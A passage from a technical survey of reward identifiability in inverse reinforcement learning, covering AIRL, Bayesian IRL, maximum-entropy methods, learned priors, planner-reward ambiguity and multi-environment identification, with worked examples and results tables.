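$$D=\frac{1}{1+\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-f(s,a,s')}}$$

The learner's reward, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, then equals $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so the learner maximises the score $f$ plus an entropy bonus. After training, the researcher discards $h$ and uses $g$ as the reward in new environments.

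Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where any action in one particular state earned a reward of 1. The state-only version recovered this reward up to a constant, and an agent using it behaved optimally when the transition probabilities changed. When $g$ could also depend on the action, the learned reward contained shaping, and an agent using it in the new environment did only slightly better than random.

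In a second experiment, a simulated point had to reach a goal in a maze by going around a wall, on the left during training and on the right during testing. State-only AIRL was the one method that reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot that learned to run forwards. The researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs on the altered robot. GAN-GCL is a related method that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps, and GAIL learns to imitate without recovering a reward.

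| Method | Score |
|---|---:|
| Policy copied with GAIL | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, reward depends on state and action | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, reward depends on state only | −43.4 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

With the AIRL reward, the robot learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, while the competing methods failed to move it forwards. But it reached only about 41 per cent of the score that the same training algorithm achieved with the true reward. GAN-GCL failed even with a state-only reward, but it had also performed badly on the original task, so its scores are weak evidence about whether a state-only reward helps with transfer.

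The restriction can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On the Half-Cheetah running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on the action and 891.9 with a state-only reward. One probable reason is that the task's true reward includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action.

### What the adversarial method identifies

Kang considers the case where AIRL's training succeeds perfectly. The learner then behaves exactly like the demonstrator, so the best classifier does no better than chance and $D$ is 0.5 everywhere. By the formula for $D$, this means $f(s,a,s')=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The score is therefore just the log-policy reward, and anything more that AIRL learns about the reward must come from how $f$ splits into $g$ and $h$.

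If $g$ can depend on the action, the split is arbitrary. For any $h$ at all, setting $g(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma h(s')+h(s)$ gives the same score. Kang proves that the split is unique, up to a constant, under four conditions:

- The true reward and the learned reward depend only on the state.
- The environment is deterministic.
- All states are linked, and the agent both enters and leaves each of them.
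- Training reaches the exact optimum.

The proof compares the learned functions with the true reward $r$ and value $V$. At the optimum, the learned score equals the true one, $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. Write $\Delta=h-V$ for the error in the shaping part. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$g(s)-r(s)=\Delta(s)-\gamma\Delta(s')$$

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so $\Delta$ must be the same at every next state the agent can choose from $s$. Linked states therefore have the same $\Delta$. If all states are linked, $\Delta$ is a constant $c$, and $g$ differs from the true reward only by $(1-\gamma)c$. In the café example, $\Delta$ can take one value at the cafés and another at the restaurants, so AIRL may return either of the two conflicting rewards.

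Kang shows that dropping any of the conditions removes the guarantee. With random outcomes, it may also be impossible to match $f$ to $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, because only $f$ depends on the state the agent happens to reach. According to Kang, a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues avoids this mismatch by averaging $h$ over the possible next states. But the reward can still be ambiguous, as with A, B and C above, where the averages hide the difference.

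These results do not explain how well AIRL did on the damaged robot. Neural networks rarely reach an exact optimum, and the test shows that an approximate solution can still transfer better than a copied policy. But the test does not guarantee that a reward learned for a different robot will be close to the true one.

### Tasks with a fixed end

A reward that depends on the action can be unique without an anchor if the task has a deadline and the reward does not change over time. Suppose the agent in the two-state world has only two presses left. The last press cannot affect later rewards, so that choice depends only on the buttons' immediate rewards. Under the true reward, the agent presses both equally often on the last press, which shows that the buttons have the same immediate reward. With two presses left, it presses the button leading to state 2 with probability 0.71, which shows that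 state 2 is worth 1 more than state 1. As with the quadratic costs, we can use behaviour near the deadline to separate immediate rewards from future ones.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Kim, Shiragur and colleagues studies when this works in general and distinguishes two levels of identifiability. A reward is weakly identifiable if behaviour determines how much total reward differs between trajectories that start in the same state. It is strongly identifiable if behaviour also determines the reward of every state and action, up to one constant.

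For a softmax agent in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, weak identifiability always holds. The probability of each trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the ratio of two trajectories' frequencies gives the difference between their totals. Recovering individual rewards from the totals requires solving a system of linear equations, one per trajectory. If the trajectories are too alike, some rewards remain undetermined.

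Kim and colleagues turn this into a question about a graph. Each node is a state paired with an action, and an arrow joins two nodes if one can directly follow the other. The graph is coverable if, after some fixed number of steps from the start, the agent could be at any node. It is aperiodic if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. The café example is periodic, because returning to the same place always takes an even number of steps. Kim and colleagues also give efficient algorithms for testing identifiability, which a researcher who knows the environment can run before collecting any demonstrations.

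Cao, Cohen and Szpruch extend the result to tasks with any known final reward. If the environment is deterministic and aperiodic, and the agent can get from any state to any other, a long enough deadline makes the reward unique up to a constant. If the starting state also lets the agent stay put, and every other state is at most $d$ steps away, $d+1$ steps are enough, which is two steps in the two-state world. They also give conditions for random environments, where the agent again needs enough independent actions. In an example of the difficulty from Kim and colleagues, every action leads to a random state, so a softmax agent chooses its actions equally often even if one state is worth 10 more than the rest.

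### What partial demonstrations break

All these results assume that the researcher knows the choice probabilities wherever the proof uses them. Using an anchor requires knowing the probability of the anchor action in every state. Harold Zurcher replaced no engine before 82,400 miles, so the observed frequency of replacement below that mileage is zero, and step 2 would take the logarithm of zero. Rust fitted a cost formula with a few parameters, which fills such gaps by extrapolation. Van der Laan and colleagues rule out such gaps by assuming that every state and every action has at least some minimum probability above zero.

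If a state is missing from the demonstrations, the researcher can't use the anchor to calculate its value, or calculate the reward of any action that leads there. The choice of anchor affects how many other states' values are lost. When the anchor is replacing the engine, which always leads back to a new engine, a gap in the records at high mileage doesn't affect the values at low mileage. If the anchor were keeping the engine, the value at each mileage would depend on the values at all higher mileages, including those beyond the end of the records.

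For state-only rewards, partial demonstrations remove links between states. A driver who sometimes turns left and sometimes right at a junction reveals how the next two junctions compare, but a driver who always turns left reveals only that the left-hand junction is at least as good. An exactly optimal driver may always choose the same turn at every junction. Combining several drivers' records restores the links only if the drivers share a reward. If no recorded trip enters or leaves a district, its rewards remain undetermined, even if the rest of the city is well linked.

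Incomplete recordings cause different problems. If the recorder omits a variable that affects where actions lead, a deterministic environment looks random, and linking is no longer enough. If the recordings stop before the deadline, they omit the most informative choices. And if the researcher doesn't know how many steps remained when a recording stopped, the deadline results do not apply even to the steps that were recorded.

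## What does a prior over rewards add, and where does it fail?

A prior gives every candidate reward a probability before the researcher sees any demonstrations. Bayes' rule then uses the demonstrations to update these probabilities into a posterior, a distribution over rewards whose spread shows how much uncertainty remains. A penalty or a hard assumption, by contrast, is meant to leave the researcher with one reward.

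### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that a demonstrator with reward $R$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,Q^*_R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\alpha\,Q^*_R(s,a')\big)}$$

This is the softmax model with $\alpha=1/\sigma$, except that the Q-value $Q^*_R$ assumes the demonstrator will make no further mistakes. If $D$ is the record of states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

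$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_i P(a_i\mid s_i,R)$$

The product is the likelihood, which measures how well $R$ explains the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir's own formula for the posterior omits the denominators of the choice probabilities, even though they depend on $R$. Used as written, the formula would give more weight to rewards that are high everywhere, so the examples below keep the denominators.

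The prior $P(R)$ depends on what the researcher knows about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution between fixed limits for a researcher who knows nothing. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they suggest a Gaussian or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero. For goal-reaching tasks, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range, since most states have low rewards and a few have high ones. They also tested a prior for adventure games in which similar situations have related rewards. For example, it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure. They recovered the rewards better with this prior than with the uniform and Gaussian ones.

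The logarithm of a prior acts as a penalty. A Gaussian prior corresponds to a squared penalty and a Laplace prior to an L1 penalty, and the centre of the prior acts as a reference reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior if the demonstrator is optimal and the researcher knows its whole policy. The Bayesian method gives the whole posterior distribution, not just the most probable reward. Ramachandran and Amir prefer to use the posterior mean because the posterior usually has several peaks. They also prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected value under the posterior.

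There is usually no formula for the mean, so they estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through a grid of possible rewards:

1. It starts at a random reward and computes the optimal policy.
2. It picks a neighbouring reward on the grid and checks whether the current policy is still optimal there. If not, a few steps of replanning usually correct it.
3. It moves to the new reward if the posterior is higher there. If the posterior is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two values.
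4. It repeats the last two steps many times and averages the rewards it visited.

Over a long run, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. With a uniform prior, the number of steps this takes grows only with the square of the number of states, provided the largest allowed reward shrinks as the number of states grows. Ramachandran and Amir consider this condition harmless because rescaling a reward doesn't change the best policy. But with $\alpha$ fixed, smaller rewards make the demonstrator's choices look more random. The proof therefore covers only cases where the demonstrations change the relative probabilities of rewards by a limited factor.

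In random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered both rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a sampler that scales better than PolicyWalk and also handles continuous states. It moves through possible Q-values instead of rewards, because computing a reward from Q-values is much easier than the reverse.

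### Odds that the demonstrations cannot change

For any two rewards, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R_1\mid D)}{P(R_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}\times\frac{P(D\mid R_1)}{P(D\mid R_2)}$$

If the rewards explain every possible demonstration equally well, the last factor is always 1 and their odds never change.

The true and shaped rewards in the two-state world are such a pair. With $\alpha=1$, both predict that the agent presses the better button 71 per cent of the time, whereas a reward of zero everywhere predicts 50 per cent. Suppose the researcher considers only these three rewards and starts with the probabilities in the first row.

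| | True reward | Shaped reward | Zero reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before any demonstrations | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| After 10 presses, 7 of the better button | 67.6% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| After 100 presses, 71 of the better button | 75.0% | 25.0% | Below 0.01% |

The demonstrations rule out the zero reward, but the odds of the true reward against the shaped one are three to one in every row, and more presses, however many, would not change them.

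These odds matter when the environment changes. Suppose the two buttons' effects are exchanged in state 1, as before, so that pressing "switch" there now leaves the agent in state 1. The shaped reward gives 9 for that action, so the mean reward under the final posterior is 2.25 for it, but only 0.75 for pressing "stay" in state 2. An agent that maximises this mean reward stays in state 1 forever and earns nothing under the true reward. The shaped reward is less probable but dominates the mean because its values are larger. The agent would move to state 2 only if the true reward had a probability above 91 per cent.

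A narrow posterior may mean that the demonstrations were informative, or only that the prior was narrow. To tell which, the researcher has to compare the posterior with the prior along each direction in weight space. In the example with the view and the quiet, the demonstrations would narrow the distribution over the sum of the two weights but leave the distribution over their difference as wide as it was under the prior.

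### What maximum entropy selects

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning always arrives at a single distribution over behaviour, but several rewards may produce that distribution, so the method does not remove this ambiguity without a prior.

Suppose a driver can take a route with no tolls, one toll or two tolls, and pays 0.5 tolls per trip on average. The driver might split trips evenly between the first two routes, or take the free route three times out of four and the two-toll route otherwise. Many other mixtures are possible. Of all the mixtures with this average, the method of Ziebart and colleagues selects the one with the highest entropy, which uses the three routes on 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 per cent of trips.

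A reward of −0.83 per toll produces this mixture, but so does any shaped version of that reward, or the same reward with any constant added to all three routes. To choose a single reward, a researcher still has to add a prior, a penalty or an assumption about the reward's form.

### Priors learned from related tasks

An informative prior needs evidence from outside the demonstrations. This evidence could be a reward that a designer wrote by hand (as in inverse reward design) or demonstrations of other tasks.

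*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes two common ways of learning from other tasks. One finds starting values for a reward network so that a single step of gradient descent adapts it to a new task. These starting values act as a reference reward. The other trains one reward function for all the tasks, with an extra input that represents the task. Either approach can separate two features only if they occurred separately in some of the earlier tasks.

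Liu and Zhang consider a robot that has between two and 25 demonstrations of a new task, such as opening a door, and 200 of each of several related tasks. The robot can practise the new task but not the related ones. Its reward has two parts:

$$r(s,a,s')=d(s,a)+\lambda\,[\,p(s)-p(s')\,]$$

The function $d$ estimates whether an action fits the demonstrated task. Training on all the tasks lets it recognise suitable actions in situations that the few new demonstrations don't cover. The function $p$ estimates how many steps the robot is from a state that a demonstrator would visit. Training sets $p$ to zero in demonstrated states and pushes it as high as possible elsewhere, subject to the limit that it can't fall by more than one step between consecutive states. As a result, $p$ measures the length of the shortest known path back to a demonstrated state.

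The second part is potential shaping with $-p$ as the potential, except that it lacks a discount factor. It helps the robot recover from mistakes, while most of the information from other tasks enters through $d$.

Liu and Zhang tested nine navigation and manipulation tasks. The table gives the average success rates for their method and some of the alternatives.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---:|
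| Two-part reward | 81.2% |
| Policy copied from demonstrations of all tasks | 40.7% |
| GAIL | 35.9% |
| AIRL trained on all tasks | 26.1% |
| Meta-learned reward with a task variable | 11.0% |

Without the demonstrations of other tasks, the method did only about as well in most environments as with $p$ alone, so the related tasks contributed. The low score of the meta-learned reward is weaker evidence against such priors, because Liu and Zhang attribute it to a training budget too small for that method. The experiments also don't test whether the two-part reward transfers. The robot learns it together with the policy, and Liu and Zhang state that it can't be reused to train a new policy from scratch.

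### The state of the world as evidence

Someone who finds an elaborate house of cards will take care not to knock it down, even without having seen anyone build it. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) explains that a person must have built it, and that person wouldn't have put in so much effort without caring about it.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It starts from a single observed state and no recorded actions, an extreme case of learning from partial demonstrations. For each candidate reward, it calculates how probable the observed state would be, given the ways people with that reward could have behaved.

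Suppose a vase stands on the shortest path across a room. A resident who didn't care about the vase would take that path, and break the vase, half the time, while one who cared would always walk around it. Before looking, the researcher assigns a 1 per cent probability that the resident cares. An indifferent resident would have only one chance in 1,024 of leaving the vase intact after ten crossings, so finding it intact raises the probability that the resident cares to 91 per cent. After a single crossing, the probability would rise only to 2 per cent. The strength of the evidence from an intact vase therefore depends on how many crossings the researcher assumes took place.

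In small test environments, Shah and colleagues found that a robot can infer from the initial state which side effects to avoid and how people want the environment arranged. Their method considers every possible past, which is feasible only in such simple environments. A follow-up paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extends the method to harder tasks by learning a compact description of the state, along with models that simulate behaviour backwards in time.

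The inference depends on knowing what people could have changed. A vase on a high shelf would survive whether or not anyone cared about it. A stain may last because nobody knows how to remove it, but an algorithm that modeled it as easy to clean would infer that people liked it.

### A posterior over a language model's reward

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to small language models. They trained a model to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to infer that reward by comparing the trained model's outputs with the original model's for the same prompts.

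The inferred reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that the language model uses to represent a text. The prior on the weights is a Gaussian centred on zero. For each pair of texts, the probability that the trained model's text is better depends on the difference between their rewards. Each output counts as a single decision with no later consequences, so potential shaping does not arise.

Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured the posterior's spread by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. On a model with one billion parameters, the log-determinant was −196 with one round and −897 with five. The share of pairs ranked correctly barely changed, from 76.0 to 75.2 per cent.

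The large fall in the log-determinant is the sum of small changes over many weights. This model represents text with 2,048 numbers, so a typical weight's standard deviation was only about 16 per cent smaller with five rounds than with one. A model with eight billion parameters reached −1,285, which Bou and colleagues interpret as a more identifiable reward. But that total covers 4,096 weights, so the average per weight is closer to zero than in the smaller model.

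The approximation also treats the weights as independent, which can make its estimate of their uncertainty too small. Suppose two features always occur together and the prior standard deviation of each weight is 1. After 100 measurements of the weights' sum, each with a standard deviation of 1, the true posterior standard deviation of each weight is 0.71, because the difference between the weights is still unknown. An approximation of this type gives 0.10. This estimate shrinks towards zero with more measurements even though the ambiguity remains, so a falling log-determinant does not show that the reward has become identifiable.

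Training new models on the inferred rewards gave better evidence. A model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

The posterior also helped identify outputs that the reward function might score wrongly. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs from the variance of the reward across the posterior. Given one affected and one clean output, the variance was higher for the affected one 86 to 88 per cent of the time. A toxicity score identified the affected output only 55 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

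### When the demonstrator errs systematically

Everything so far assumes that the researcher knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions, including what kind of mistakes it makes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, give the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student underestimated how long the task would take, as people often do. A researcher who instead assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys working through the night.

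If the researcher doesn't know what type of mistake a person makes, behaviour alone cannot reveal the person's reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. If the person perfectly maximises $R$, every pair of planner and reward in the table produces the same behaviour.

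| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward | $R$ |
| Minimises the reward | $-R$ |
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for all others |

Any reward fits the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless. Observing the person in more environments doesn't remove the problem, because someone who minimises $-R$ behaves like someone who maximises $R$ in every environment.

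Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem only by fixing the planner in advance. In the language-model audit, the probability of each comparison depends on $\alpha$ times the difference in reward, so reversing the signs of both $\alpha$ and the weights leaves every probability unchanged. If the prior gave $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ equal probability, the posterior would be symmetric about zero, and the mean reward would be zero for every text no matter how many comparisons the researcher collected.

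### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit the demonstrations, a common response is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. A prior based on this measure halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of program length.

Running the planner on the reward reproduces the person's policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But the absurd pairs can come very close to that minimum. Adding a few lines to a program for the policy gives a planner that runs the policy and ignores the reward. Adding two minus signs to a program for a reasonable pair gives the pair with the opposite reward.

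Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable pair is probably longer, because it must describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner must reproduce such differences and classify them as mistakes rather than preferences. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, between and within cultures, so the policy alone does not determine the classification.

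Suppose the shortest program for the policy is 10,000 bits long, an absurd pair takes 10,050 bits and the reasonable pair takes 10,500. The prior then favours the absurd pair by a factor of $2^{450}$. Both pairs fit perfectly, so no observation changes this.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is longer than the absurd ones, and support this with qualitative arguments. If the most compact description of someone's behaviour already contained their goals and biases, the reasonable pair might be no longer than the absurd ones. Even then, a preference for simplicity would not select it, because adding a few bits could still turn that description into an absurd pair.

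The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the reasonable pair is very short. But choosing that language would require already knowing the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that penalise long running times or limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, and find that absurd pairs still score well. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes the pairs in the table, but not mixtures that use one pair in some states and another in others.

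### Assumptions about how people plan

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the researcher needs normative assumptions, which concern what people value or what counts as a mistake. These assumptions cannot come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

Shah and colleagues tested how well rewards can be learned from a few weak assumptions. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks, and used a neural network to learn the planner. This does not determine whether the reward is $R$ or $-R$, so they added one of two further assumptions. In the first, they knew the true reward for some of the tasks and learned the planner from those. In the second, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they first trained the network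 to plan optimally and then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

The experiment used 12 simulated demonstrators on small grids. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and half also made random errors. The table shows what share of the maximum reward an optimal agent earned when it used the inferred reward. The last column shows how often each method predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls moved.

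| Method | Reward earned, all demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assume optimal behaviour | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume softmax behaviour | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
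| Exact planner instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The method with no starting assumption predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions best, but the reward it learned was almost useless. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since the planner can encode information that should go into the reward. The exact planner recovered the best reward but predicted the fewest actions correctly. Many states have several equally good actions, so a correct reward does not always determine which one the demonstrator takes. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between planner and reward pairs, even in a changed environment.

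With the same network, both ways of learning the planner did better on average than assuming a fixed type of behaviour. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's planning errors outweighed this benefit, since an exact planner earned 98 per cent with an optimal demonstrator and the learned planners only 87 to 89. The exact planner also did better for every demonstrator that was biased but made no random errors. When the demonstrator's only fault was random error, however, the exact planner earned 9 per cent and the learned planners 91. In these tests, ignoring random errors was much more harmful than ignoring biases. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may not plan the same way across tasks.

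Another option is to examine how the demonstrator makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls his bet, which makes sense if she wants to win and judges her chances from the cards, but also if she has the opposite goal of losing to flatter Bob and judges her chances from his confidence.

If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But this works only if a variable labelled as the probability of winning really represents that probability. For a human Alice, the researcher would first have to find the corresponding quantities in her brain and work out what they represent.

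## Can more varied demonstrations remove the ambiguity?

Penalties, structural assumptions and priors supply information that the demonstrations lack. A researcher who can watch the agent under different conditions may be able to get some of that information from the agent's behavior instead.

More recordings under the same conditions don't help. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gives the example of a person in a maze with three goals who always walks to the nearest one. A thousand recordings in this maze won't show where the other two goals are. If the researcher moves the walls so that another goal becomes the nearest, one recording can reveal it.

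Other types of feedback have the same limit. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that unlimited demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops in one environment can still leave the reward ambiguous if a second environment offers choices between features that always occur together in the first. In the city where every quiet road had a sea view, no feedback about possible trips could distinguish a reward for quiet from a reward for the view, but feedback from a city with one busy coast road could.

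### What survives in both environments

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that an agent's policies in two environments can be enough to determine its reward up to a constant. This holds when a softmax agent with a known $\sigma$ has the same reward in both environments, and the environments share their states and actions but differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factor.

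For each environment, there is a set of potential-shaping changes to the reward that demonstrations there can't rule out. With demonstrations from both environments, a change remains possible only if it belongs to both sets. In the two-state world with $\gamma=0.9$, let $\Phi$ be a potential for the original environment and $\Psi$ a potential for the version where the two buttons' effects are swapped in state 1. The table shows how much each potential adds to the reward.

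| Action | Hidden in the original | Hidden after the exchange |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Stay" in state 1 | $-0.1\,\Phi(1)$ | $0.9\,\Psi(2)-\Psi(1)$ |
| "Switch" in state 1 | $0.9\,\Phi(2)-\Phi(1)$ | $-0.1\,\Psi(1)$ |
| "Stay" in state 2 | $-0.1\,\Phi(2)$ | $-0.1\,\Psi(2)$ |
| "Switch" in state 2 | $0.9\,\Phi(1)-\Phi(2)$ | $0.9\,\Psi(1)-\Psi(2)$ |

A change to the reward that cannot be detected in either environment must give the same number in both columns of every row. The third row requires $\Phi(2)=\Psi(2)$, and the fourth then requires $\Phi(1)=\Psi(1)$. The first row becomes $-0.1\,\Phi(1)=0.9\,\Phi(2)-\Phi(1)$, so $\Phi(1)=\Phi(2)$, and the change can only add the same constant to every reward. The shaped reward that led the agent to the wrong state had $\Phi(1)=0$ and $\Phi(2)=10$, so observing the agent after the exchange rules it out.

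The researcher can recover the reward from the same equations. The agent presses "switch" in state 1 with probability 0.71 before the exchange and "stay" with probability 0.71 after it. For each environment, the researcher writes the reward as $\sigma\log\pi$ plus the value terms, then sets the two expressions equal. The solution is that state 2 earns 1 more per step than state 1, whichever button the agent presses.

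A second discount factor also works here. For an agent with $\gamma=0.5$ and the original buttons, the "stay" rows require $\Phi=5\Psi$ in both states, and the "switch" rows again force the potential to be constant. But a second discount factor doesn't help in the café and restaurant example, because the person never chooses between a café and a restaurant, however patient they are.

Demonstrations from two environments can also show that the assumption of a shared reward is wrong. In a city of 1,000 junctions with three roads out of each, there are 3,000 equations, one for each road, and 2,000 unknown values, one for each junction in each environment. If no values satisfy all the equations, no single reward explains both policies.

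### A test for any number of agents

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the requirement that the settings "differ enough" into a calculation. Let $P^i_a$ be the transition matrix for action $a$ in environment $i$, and let there be $k$ actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

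$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix}I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1}&I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k}&I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{bmatrix}=2|S|-1$$

The left half of the matrix generates the shaping changes of the first environment, and the right half generates those of the second. The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, but its rank is at most $2|S|-1$ because both halves can produce a constant. A lower rank means that the two environments share another hidden change. For three agents, the required rank is $3|S|-1$, in a larger matrix built the same way.

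If only the discount factor differs, the condition is the same as the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single agent. This explains the failure in the café example, where the cafés and restaurants were not linked.

Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. They also recovered the reward in a 100-cell grid by reducing how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring cell from 40 to 20 per cent of moves, or by changing only the discount factor.

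Some ambiguity remains no matter how many agents are observed. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes independently of anything the agent does. A bonus for every rainy day doesn't affect the agent's choices in any environment, so behaviour can't reveal it. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous, and prove that a reward is never identifiable up to a constant if the state contains one. Exogenous variables are common in economics, where a firm may face changes in demand or productivity that it can't influence.

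The reward may still transfer to new environments, because most predictions don't require identifying it fully. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the observed agents gives the right policy in a new environment if and only if observing another agent there would not rule out any more rewards. In a grid with random wind, they found that observing four agents, each facing a different wind distribution, was enough to plan for any other distribution, although the reward remained ambiguous.

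They found the same in a model of a firm's investment decisions. The matrix had rank 552 instead of the 799 needed, but the learned reward still predicted the firm's behaviour when productivity was much more volatile. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), two environments determined the weights exactly.

### When the environments differ only slightly

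The rank condition assumes exact knowledge of the agents' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that relying on it can badly mislead a researcher who has only demonstrations. In the paper's example, an agent earns a reward of 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes. In the second, their only effect is that one action in the bad state makes the agent slightly more likely to stay there.

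The rank condition holds however small this effect is. But if the action raises the chance of remaining by one percentage point, then with $\sigma=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ the agent avoids it 50.2 per cent of the time. An agent with the opposite reward, which prefers the bad state, would avoid it 49.8 per cent of the time. Distinguishing the two takes tens of thousands of choices in that state. A researcher with less data may infer the opposite reward, and an agent that uses it in a third environment, where actions have larger effects, will seek out the bad state.

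Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the angles between the two environments' sets of hidden changes. If the smallest angle, excluding the constant change that both sets share, is close to zero, some other change is almost undetectable in both environments. They prove that a reward learned from demonstrations in two environments transfers to any other environment if this angle is large enough relative to the error in fitting the demonstrations.

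Errors in the transition probabilities cause a similar problem, because small errors can make a matrix with too low a rank appear to have the required rank. To guard against this, Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to exceed the product of the error in the transition matrices, $\sqrt{2|A|}$ and the larger discount factor.

### Experiments on an exactly optimal agent

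An exactly optimal agent reveals only which option is better, so each environment gives the researcher an inequality. In the fork example, going left earns 1 and the room on the right holds an unknown reward $x$. Suppose the researcher lengthens the left-hand path one step at a time. If $x=0.5$, the demonstrator still goes left when the delay is seven steps, since $0.9^7=0.478$ is more than $0.9\times0.5=0.45$, but goes right when the delay is eight steps. These two observations place $x$ between 0.48 and 0.53.

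The researcher needs a gamble to find out how bad a trap in the room is, because a longer path can't show this. If the demonstrator accepts a one in twelve chance of the trap when they otherwise get a reward of 1, but refuses a one in ten chance, then the trap's reward $x$ is between −11 and −9.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds an algorithm from choices like these, for rewards that depend only on the state and a researcher who can create any transitions:

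1. The researcher pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The preferred states go through to the next round, until one best state remains. A second knockout finds the worst state.
2. In every other state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. The researcher adjusts $\alpha$ by repeated halving to find where the agent's choice changes.

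One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required accuracy. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.001, about 30 environments are enough.

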